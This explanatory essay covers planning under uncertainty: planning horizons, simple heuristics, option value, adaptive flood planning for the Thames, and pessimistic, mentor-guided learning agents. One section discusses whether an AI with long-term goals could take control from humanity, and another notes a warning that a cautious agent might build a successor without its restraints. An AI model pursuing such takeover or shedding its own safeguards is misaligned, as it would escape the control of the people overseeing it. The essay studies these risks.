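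*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a problem that limit the loss from short plans when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand later built on two of these features. A short plan comes close to the full optimum if today's action has little influence on tomorrow's situation, or if no situation is much worse to be in than another. The fishery has neither feature, since one decision leads to a situation that is permanently worse.

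A real planner has to weigh the risk of missing a distant danger against the errors in her model. *HaM-World* (2026) tested an AI system that learns a model of its surroundings and replans after every real observation. On four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six lowered the system's scores on the three tasks other than pole balancing by between 9% and 86%, and planning took three to five times as long.

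A model that forecasts the next step more accurately doesn't always support longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on one navigation task, and the version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. Its greater accuracy may have made extreme moves look clearly best, so that the planner committed to them too readily. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions were too few to separate the two explanations.

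A planner can look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), a program estimated how quickly its model's errors built up around each state, and planned further ahead where they built up slowly. It learned more efficiently than programs without this adjustment. A conservationist could likewise plan her hand-clearing several seasons ahead, but her experiments with an unfamiliar insect only one season ahead.

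### Why a crude rule can beat a detailed model

Shortening a plan is one way of ignoring information in order to make fewer mistakes. Statisticians explain why this can work by dividing the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

*Irreducible error* comes from randomness that no model can remove. *Bias* is a model's tendency to be too high or too low on average. *Variance* is how much its forecasts would change if it were fitted to a different sample of data.

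Suppose a field yields 10 tonnes of wheat in an average year. A farmer's rule of thumb is to forecast 8 tonnes every year. This forecast has a bias of −2 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 4, ignoring irreducible error. A detailed model fitted to a few harvests is right on average, but its forecasts have a standard deviation of 3, so its expected squared error is 9. The rule of thumb is therefore better. With four times as many harvests, the detailed model's variance would fall to about 2.25, and the farmer should switch to it.

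Adding true information to a model can make its predictions worse. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) use the example of predicting how many miles a car will last. The car's make and design are useful predictors, and the driver's weight may have a slight effect. But including the driver's weight gives the model another way to fit chance patterns in the data, which can increase the error from variance more than it reduces the error from bias.

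### Dividing the money equally

Investors face this trade-off when they divide money among shares or funds. The textbook method is to estimate each asset's average return and how the assets rise and fall together, then calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk. For 25 assets, this requires 350 estimates, while putting the same amount into each asset requires none.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. They used three measures, including the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment by the portfolio's volatility. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. Errors in the models' estimates outweighed the gains from optimising.

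DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the textbook method and its extensions would need to outperform equal division. Using figures based on the American stock market, they found that these methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. The study's own estimates used five or ten years of data at a time.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy did best on every dataset and measure. But optimising strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti made 72 comparisons at a lenient threshold, so luck alone could account for perhaps seven of these cases. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets.

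The length of the record made a large difference. On a dataset of ten American industries and the overall market, equal division had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.22. The basic optimised portfolio scored 0.06 when it used the latest ten years of data, and 0.39 when it used all the data available at the time, which grew from ten years to about forty. With perfect hindsight it would have scored 0.55. Optimising therefore had a real advantage to offer on this dataset, but it took decades of data to obtain part of it.

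These results are a weaker argument for simple rules than they first appear. A strategy that doesn't win in every market can still be the better choice in a particular one. Many of the "assets" were themselves broad portfolios, so an investor who divided her money equally among them was spreading it over many companies. Someone who did the same with eleven individual companies would take much more risk.

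### Finding the right rule

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies simple rules, or *heuristics*, that deliberately leave out information. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that using less information and calculation can make judgments more accurate. One example is the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of only one of the players in a tennis match predicts that player will win. Another is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Gigerenzer's research examines which rules suit which environments, a question he calls *ecological rationality*, and doesn't claim that simple rules are always better.

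Collins, in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*, reports an objection that goes further. A person can give an unreliable detailed model a small weight instead of ignoring it. If the farmer multiplies the detailed forecast by 0.3 and the rule of thumb by 0.7, then adds the two, the bias is −1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.9. The expected error is then 1.96 + 0.81 = 2.77, which is lower than 4 for the rule and 9 for the model. To choose the weight well, though, the farmer has to know roughly how unreliable each forecast is.

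Thorstad and Mogensen use heuristics to address the problem of cluelessness, which they think arises even when we decide what time to get up. Investigating all the long-term effects of sleeping late would take years, far longer than we have to make the decision.

Their answer draws on Herbert Simon's distinction between *substantive* rationality, which concerns what to do, and *procedural* rationality, which concerns how to decide. The two can come apart. A man named Frank buys the shares that his evidence favours, but only because voices in his head recommend them. He makes the right choice by an irrational method. Thorstad and Mogensen think we can often recognise a sensible method even when we can't tell which option is best, and they give three examples:

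- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-term effects.
- Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organisation decide if possible, or else compare a few options using much simpler models.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly, considering only the near future.

They justify the simpler methods partly by the effort saved and partly by the trade-off between bias and variance. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* objects to the second justification, arguing that the trade-off is irrelevant when the model leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of, and that our intuitions about which methods work well are unreliable when the goal is to improve the distant future.

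The objection is a serious one, because the formula for expected error assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. We have good evidence that a simple rule for when to get up gets people to work on time, but nobody has measured how such rules affect the 24th century. A planner with data can hold some back and test her rules on it, as Jiang and colleagues did with horizons, but in an unfamiliar setting she has no such data. It still makes sense for her to choose the method that takes less effort if neither has a known advantage, but this gives her no reason to prefer one low-effort rule to another.

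### Does intelligence matter less over long spans?

If long plans suffer most from uncertainty, a more intelligent planner may gain little by making them. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* to question whether an AI with long-term goals could take control from humanity. They reason that a more intelligent planner loses its forecasting advantage beyond the prediction horizon, so the advantage should be large for short tasks such as designing a bridge or writing software, and much smaller for running a company over a decade.

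They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have a decisive advantage, because elaborate strategies that work only if every step goes as planned are of little use in an unpredictable world.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive test. Doctors scored 7.4 and economists 7.0, while members of parliament scored 6.4 and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7. Those executives nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that companies would choose much cleverer leaders if intelligence were the key to long-range decisions.

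The same figures show that intelligence has some value in these jobs. Executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest, well above the population average. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that companies may accept a lower score in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. A reader of the essay objected to its division of jobs because scientists can also pursue long-term programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

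AI Impacts accepts that each extra unit of intelligence may bring less benefit where chaos limits prediction. But it argues this shows only that the advantage is smaller than one might expect, not that it is close to zero. Finding good heuristics is itself difficult, and people are bad at predicting many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

A planner can also pursue a distant goal through a series of short plans, correcting each one as she goes. If an AI system is better than a person at each short step, its advantages can add up over years, even if it can't plan any further ahead. Barak and Edelman answer that people would have short-range AI tools of their own. Their conclusion therefore depends less on how far ahead anyone can plan than on whether people's tools would be as good as the AI systems working against them.

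## When is it worth keeping options open?

The fishery manager could not withdraw the licences he had issued, so planning again each year did not help him. He might have done better to license a few boats and decide about the rest once he knew more about the stock. Waiting would have meant giving up some of the catch, but he could then have used what he learned. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed a way to weigh the losses from waiting against the benefit of learning more. The value of leaving a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls it "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

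### A valley that nobody can restore

Suppose a planner must decide whether to let a company develop a wild valley. Development brings in 10 immediately. In the long run, it is equally likely to be worth 30 more or 30 less than leaving the valley wild, and nobody can restore the valley afterwards. If she waits, she loses the 10 but learns which outcome to expect before she decides.

| | Good news (probability 0.5) | Bad news (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
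|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 |
| Wait, then develop whatever the news | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| Wait, then develop only if the news is good | 30 | 0 | 15 |

A planner who ignores the chance to learn compares only the first two rows, so she develops now. A planner who allows for learning also considers the third row, and waits. Both use the same probabilities, and neither is especially averse to risk. The first planner's mistake is to treat a choice she could make later as one she has to make today.

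The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on how good the good outcome is, because she develops in that outcome whether or not she waits. If it were worth 300 instead of 30, developing now would be worth 145 and waiting 150, so the difference would still be 5. By waiting, she gives up the immediate gain of 10 but avoids a half chance of losing 30, which is worth 15. If the immediate gain were more than 15, she should develop at once. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investors, which is to go ahead only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring.

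The news also has to be reliable. Suppose it is right only four times in five. Developing after good news is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 on average. She gets good news half the time, so waiting is worth 9, less than the 10 she could have had at the start. With these figures, waiting is better only if the news is right more than five times in six.

Option value can exceed the benefit a planner gets from being able to learn. Hanemann (1989) showed that the two are distinct in *Information and the concept of option value*. In the valley, learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 15, so the option value is 15. But the planner already had a plan worth 10, so being able to learn makes her only 5 better off.

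These results are simplest when the planner must develop either the whole valley or none of it. Hanemann found that some of the results need changing if the planner can develop any fraction of it. Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the general tendency to favour holding back when a choice is irreversible and the planner expects to learn more later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. For instance, a family that would otherwise go hungry this year may have to sell its land now, even if it expects to know next year what the land is worth.

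### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

The valley planner knew the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Robert Lempert, a researcher at the American institute RAND, works on decisions where people know neither with any confidence. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive in such cases, and recommends a method called *robust decision making*. Analysts still use computer models, but to test plans instead of to forecast:

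1. They propose several policies.
2. They run each policy through a model under many different assumptions, from thousands to millions of times.
3. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to deal with those failures and test them again.

Analysts often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course notes, gives a formula adapted from work by Lempert and Collins. In simplified form, the regret of policy *a* in scenario *x* is

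regret(*a*, *x*) = (highest value of any policy in *x*) − (value of *a* in *x*).

A water company, for example, has to plan for a climate that may become drier. The table shows the value of three plans in three scenarios.

| Plan | Rainfall as now | Somewhat drier | Much drier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rely on the river | 10 | 8 | −20 | 24 |
| B: build a small reservoir | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
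| C: build a large reservoir | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the climate becomes much drier, plan C scores highest, at 4, and plan A scores −20, so A's regret is 24. B's largest regret is 4, which occurs when rainfall stays as it is and B scores 6 while A scores 10. C also has its largest regret in that scenario, at 6. A company that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should choose B, although B is not the best plan in any of the three scenarios.

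The table also shows that the choice depends on the probability of a much drier climate. If the two milder scenarios are equally likely, A has the highest expected value when that probability is below about 14%, B when it is between about 14% and 43%, and C when it is above about 43%. The company's advisers may disagree about the exact figure but still agree that it lies between 14% and 43%.

Oddly, when a company chooses by regret, adding a plan that nobody wants can change its choice. Suppose someone proposes a desalination plant worth −10 in the first two scenarios and 9 in the third, a much drier climate. The plant's largest regret is 20, so the company will not build it. But the best available value in the third scenario is now 9 instead of 4, which raises B's largest regret to 7 and leaves C's at 6. The company should now switch from B to C, though it has learned nothing new about either.

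The choice of scenarios matters even more. If the analysts had left out the much drier climate, A would have had no regret. Running the model a million times doesn't solve this problem, because each run only changes the settings of the same model. The refrigerator manufacturer of 1930 could have tried every combination of CFC price, number of leaks and toxicity of the gas, and none of the runs would have included damage to the ozone layer.

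Revising the plans is often more useful than ranking them. A fails only if the climate becomes much drier, so the company could rely on the river for now, buy land for a reservoir, and build it if the river falls below a certain level. Suppose this revised plan is worth 9 and 7 in the first two scenarios, 1 less than A in each, and 1 in the third because the reservoir is finished late. By postponing the reservoir, the company limits its largest regret to 3, compared with 4 for B.

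### When to switch

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues developed a method called *adaptive pathways* for plans of this kind. A pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which stays in use until conditions reach a level it can't cope with. Because the next measure takes time to build, managers have to start on it earlier, at a *trigger point*:

trigger point = limit of the present measure − (rate of change × lead time).

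The *lead time* is how long it takes to get the next measure working. Suppose a town's sea walls are high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year and new walls take 30 years to plan and build, the town should start work on them when the sea has risen by 20 centimetres. It can tell when to start by measuring the sea level, without having to predict the date.

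The method still requires a forecast of how fast the sea will rise once work begins. If the rate doubles at that point, the sea will reach the limit in 15 years, with the new walls half finished. The method therefore replaces a forecast for the whole century with one for the lead time, which helps a great deal if the next measure takes two years to build and much less if it takes 30. Like the battery owner using receding-horizon planning, managers keep observing and revising, but they must also decide in advance what to watch and which measures to keep available.

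### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has followed an adaptive plan for London and the Thames Estuary since 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes a 90-centimetre rise in sea level by 2100, but managers can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They track ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. They review the evidence every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

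The most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The agency closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to come over the walls upstream. One of the plan's thresholds is an average of 50 closures a year, which Carbon Brief, a climate news site, describes as the limit of the barrier's effectiveness. Engineers can't service the gates properly if the gates close more often than that.

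PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, reports that the barrier closed eight times in the 1980s and 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14. One such winter isn't enough to cross the threshold, which applies to the average number of closures. If the barrier closed 50 times in one year and five times in each of nine others, the average would be 9.5. Averaging prevents a single bad winter from triggering a project costing billions of pounds, but it also delays the response if the bad winters continue.

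The first response is to raise the walls upstream, so that the Environment Agency can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often. The second is to upgrade or replace the barrier. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for this, from improving the present gates to building a new barrier with locks further downstream. If the projections change, the required wall heights stay the same and only the deadlines move, so a faster rise in sea level would mean doing the same work sooner.

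In 2023 the Environment Agency completed its first full update of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan and brought several deadlines forward. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that owners now have to raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency also has to choose an option for the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. For the defences downstream of the barrier, it raised its estimate of planning time from five years to between 10 and 15.

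The agency originally favoured two of the seven options, but by 2023 their costs and benefits were so close to those of the others that it decided to keep all seven open. This is sensible only if later evidence is likely to show that some are better than others. If the options will always be about equally good, the agency gains almost nothing by waiting to choose, and it has to pay for the wait.

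### A deadline that may already be too late

The 2023 plan requires the chosen option to be working by 2070. On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of a 15-year monitoring review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that senior agency officials told the *Financial Times* that August that London may need a replacement for the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060. They said the gates were wearing out faster because the agency was closing them more often than it had expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates.

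If those figures are right, the planned date for the decision is too late. The longest estimate of the building time is thirty years, so London may have needed to decide by 2020 to be ready by 2050, or may have until 2030 to be ready by 2060. That estimate is plausible, given how long the present barrier took. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the flood of 1953 led to the demand for a barrier, work began in 1974, and Queen Elizabeth opened it ten years later. The agency has not publicly adopted the earlier dates. Its director of flood management told the *Financial Times* that it was "actively assessing options".

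The sea is only one reason the number of closures has risen. The Environment Agency explains that, over several decades, it also came to use the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, which was not its original purpose. If this continued, the barrier would become too unreliable before 2070. The agency therefore plans to change how it operates the barrier in 2035 and to stop using it against smaller river floods. Managers can use an indicator to see that they are approaching a limit, but they still have to find out why before they can choose the right response.

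### What flexibility costs

The change in 2035 will keep the barrier in service for longer, but the agency expects it to increase the risk of river flooding for some households in west London. Although the agency intends to work with them on other protection, they will bear part of the burden of an option that benefits the rest of the city.

Keeping the options open also ties up land. Until the agency chooses one, it needs the right to use land for all of them. It has marked out four square kilometres at one possible site for a new barrier and seven at another, and would need more for flood storage. The exact sites will be much smaller, but demand for land along the estuary is very high, and nobody can safely build housing on a plot that may be needed for the end of a barrier. Choosing early would release most of this land. Keeping the options open therefore means spending money and giving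 up development, just as it meant giving up 10 in the valley example.

Waiting can also close options. The OECD points out that either choice in a decision may cause irreversible losses. Money spent on a fishing fleet is hard to recover because the boats have few other uses, and a species that dies out while officials wait for better evidence is gone for good. The conservationist can't recall the moth once she releases it, but if she spends five years testing it in cages, the prickly pear may spread too far to clear by hand. She should count both losses before deciding which choice leaves her more options.

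Suppose that, in the valley example, there is a probability *q* that the developer will go elsewhere while the planner waits. Waiting is then worth 15 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 10 if *q* is above one third.

The calculation is the same if the developer stays but *q* is the probability that the planner will develop even after bad news, perhaps because the company lobbied her during the delay. If she does, she suffers the loss she waited to avoid. Option value therefore depends on both what the people in charge will know and what they will do about it.

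Protecting the Thames depends on many owners. ICE, the professional body for British civil engineers, reports that more than 3,000 own riverbank defences, and that many of these defences will need replacing or raising substantially. Rosanes reports that some people inside the Environment Agency doubt it can get enough landowners to cooperate in raising the upstream walls. Funding is uncertain too. The agency promised a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap between government funds and the projected costs, including how to pay for a new barrier, but Rosanes reports that in August 2026 nobody had yet settled how to fund the £20 billion.

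### Do flexible plans do better?

Some evidence suggests that businesses behave as the theory of option value recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the timing and size of capacity additions at Canadian copper mines fitted the theory well, including its prediction that a mine will wait to expand until the copper price reaches a certain level. This shows that managers act as though they value waiting, but not that the mines earned more than they would have by following a simpler rule.

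Evidence about large public plans is weaker still. When analysts compare a flexible plan with a fixed one in a computer model, the flexible plan often does better because it can respond to events in the model. But the simulated managers usually see the trigger for changing course and act on it, and the simulated future contains only what the analysts put in. For a fair real-world test, researchers would need to watch many similar estuaries for several decades, some with fixed plans and some with flexible ones.

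In 2012 the managers of the Thames plan expected to have until 2065 to raise the upstream walls. By 2023 their routine monitoring and review had shown that they needed to finish by 2050, which left them 27 years. An agency with a fixed plan might also have noticed this, because it could still have checked its figures. But it would have been less likely to keep several sites available for a new barrier. No one will know what those sites are worth until London has to choose one.

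## When does caution help, and when does it do harm?

The Environment Agency's caution takes land and money. Anyone who plays safe gives up something, even if only the benefit a bolder option would have brought. That loss is easiest to justify where predictions are no longer reliable, so decision-makers need a way to tell where that is.

### Signs that a forecast has become unreliable

A forecaster with a long record can compare her errors with those of a simple baseline. A common measure is

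skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the baseline).

Suppose a fishery manager's model misses next year's catch by 20 tonnes on average, while the historical average misses it by 50. The model's skill is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If it misses the catch five years ahead by 55 tonnes, its skill is 1 − 55/50 = −0.1, and he would do better to use the historical average. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the model can forecast before its skill falls to zero. He needs many old forecasts with known outcomes to find it.

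Without such a record, he can fit several models to the same data and check how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this difference measures uncertainty caused by lack of data, not the randomness of the world itself. Ten models fitted to thousands of throws of a fair die will all give each face a probability of one sixth, although none can predict the next throw. Their predictions may differ widely for a lopsided die that nobody has thrown. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because models that rest on the same assumptions can make the same mistake.

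The manager can also check how far the present case is from those in his data. If his records cover water temperatures from 8 to 14 degrees, he should trust the model less at 17. This check works only for features somebody has recorded, and the refrigerator manufacturer of 1930 had no records of gases in the stratosphere.

### Subtracting a penalty

Once a chooser has a measure of her uncertainty, she can subtract it from her estimate:

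score = estimated value − λ × spread.

The spread is how much her models disagree, and λ sets how cautious she is. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10 and a spread of 12, and option B has an estimated value of 6 and a spread of 1. If λ is 1, A scores −2 and B scores 5, so she chooses B. If λ is 0.2, A scores 7.6 and B scores 5.8, and she chooses A. The choice switches when λ is about 0.36.

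Researchers use this rule in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records and can't try out actions. It may overrate an action that has few records. A restaurant with a single five-star review may look better than one that averages 4.5 stars over 500 reviews, but that one review could easily be luck. A program that compares thousands of actions will find many such flukes, and the penalty makes it less likely to choose them.

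Suppose the true value of every option lies within one penalty of its estimate. An option is then worth at least its score, and a rival is worth at most its score plus two penalties. So the option with the highest score can be worse than any rival by at most twice that rival's penalty. *MOPO* (2020) proves a similar guarantee for whole policies, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic program can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee is weak for rivals that the data cover badly. In the example, A could be worth anything from −2 to 22, so by choosing B she may miss out on as much as 17.

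*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind to learning for real robots. But *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites recent evidence that pessimism may make programs worse at handling situations their data doesn't cover, and other researchers are developing methods without an explicit penalty.

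*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that programs able to collect new data usually do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty. With a bonus of one unit of spread, A scores 22 and B scores 7. The program tries A, and if A turns out badly, it learns from the result and can switch to B. So the same uncertainty can count against an option or in its favour, depending on whether the chooser can learn from trying it and recover if it goes wrong.

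### A pessimist with a mentor

If a mistake could be permanent, an agent can't safely learn by trying everything. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this situation. It holds many models of the world and chooses as follows:

1. It ranks the models by how probable they are, given everything it has observed.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%.
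3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it has kept.
4. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.

Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can choose an action for it. The agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor might do. It lets the mentor choose if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

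Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

To see why, take an event such as the failure of a dam. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the dam fails, then predicts zero reward for ever. Until the failure, this pessimistic model makes the same predictions as the true one, so any observation that counts against it counts equally against the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the pessimistic model, and every plan that breaks the dam has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or, if there isn't a better one, asks the mentor, so it can avoid breaking the dam without being told that dams matter.

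The amount of pessimism this takes can be enormous. If the gloomy model starts with probability *w*, the theorem says that

probability of never being first to cause the event ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

If *w* is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 99.999999% for this bound to reach 99%. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could take every action for an initial period. The true model would normally gain probability as observations came in, and the gloomy model's probability would rise in proportion.

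The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the real mentor is among its models of mentors, and that the rewards it receives never fall below some small positive amount. The safety result covers only events that a program can detect with limited computation, and it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor wouldn't cause one. Even when these conditions hold, the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

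In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) found a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from anything unfamiliar and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent sees a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 from now on. Even if it would otherwise get the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1, so it hands over control.

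The agent also learns by occasionally following a randomly chosen mentor. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that their agent eventually catches up with a single mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that theirs catches up with the best of several, and they showed how fast. If the agent runs for a thousand times as long, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows little more than a hundredfold.

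If *L* is large enough, their agent will never cause a simple new event before a mentor does. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra binary digit in that program doubles the *L* required. This agent can't be computed exactly either. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve something its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraints.

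### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that needs to measure how much its present situation resembles ones in which a mentor has already advised it, but doesn't need a set of models of the whole world. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, because a low average risk is no use if one failure ends everything.

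Their first result is that an agent that asks for help more and more rarely is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, so that advice about one is no help with the others. There are too many sections for the agent to ask about each, so it has to guess in most of them, and over a long enough run its small mistakes will almost certainly add up to a catastrophe.

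The prospects improve under two assumptions. One is *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

extra risk from reusing the advice ≤ *L* × distance between the situations.

Here *L* is a fixed number that measures how quickly advice becomes less reliable with distance. If *L* is 0.02 and the situations are half a unit apart, reusing the advice adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. The agent follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. As runs get longer, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

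An agent could satisfy this theorem and still achieve nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. In their example, an agent faces two untried doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It can't find out which is which without going through one, but it can ask a mentor who knows. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer.

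Requests can become rarer and still be very frequent. Plaut and colleagues' limit on the number of requests over *T* steps grows as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 requests if *n* is 1 and about 530,000 if *n* is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray looks much like one of 3.1 millimetres, but if cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres, they differ in the way that matters. Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

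### The bad prognosis

All these agents rely on somebody who already knows how to act safely. A government deciding about a new technology has no such mentor, because nobody has lived with it yet.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when the stakes are as high as the future of humanity, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one. He reasoned that evolution makes small changes, so many of them can fail without disaster, whereas modern technology makes large changes that may be impossible to reverse. He allowed that a person may gamble with what belongs to her, and that a nation may risk a great deal to escape a greater evil. But he thought nobody may risk humanity's existence for the sake of improvement, since people can live without the improvement and future generations haven't agreed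 to the risk.

Governments have adopted less sweeping versions of this idea, known as the *precautionary principle*:

- The Rio Declaration of 1992 rules out an excuse. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.
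- The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 goes furthest. It says that activities should not proceed where people don't fully understand their possible harmful effects.

The Rio version is hard to object to but gives very little guidance, because it leaves open how much evidence of a threat is enough and which measures are worth their cost. The World Charter gives a definite answer, but it would forbid almost everything, because nobody fully understands the effects of anything new.

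### The argument from ruin

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues made a mathematical case for strict precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). A person who keeps repeating a gamble with a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end. If the risk is 1% per round, the probability of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the probability of surviving 500 is less than 1%. Early winnings don't help, because someone who is ruined can't go on playing. Taleb and his colleagues concluded that people should not weigh costs against benefits in the usual way when the possible harm is both irreversible and global, but they accepted ordinary risk management for local harms.

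The arithmetic applies only if the risk stays the same each time. If people learn enough from each round to halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the probability of surviving forever is about 98%. The argument also depends on having a safe alternative. If humanity faced a 0.5% risk of ruin from natural causes in every round, its chance of surviving 100 rounds would be about 61%. A technology that removed this risk but carried a single 5% chance of ruin would raise the figure to 95%, so refusing it would be more dangerous.

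The most controversial claim Taleb and his colleagues made was that genetically modified crops belong in the forbidden class because they could spread worldwide. Opponents answered that Taleb's group had not identified a realistic way for such crops to cause global ruin, and that ordinary plant breeding also spreads new genes. The argument applies to nearly every innovation if a merely conceivable path to ruin is enough to forbid something. Requiring a plausible path narrows it, but then somebody has to judge how plausible the path is, which can't be settled by the arithmetic.

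### Precautions carry risks too

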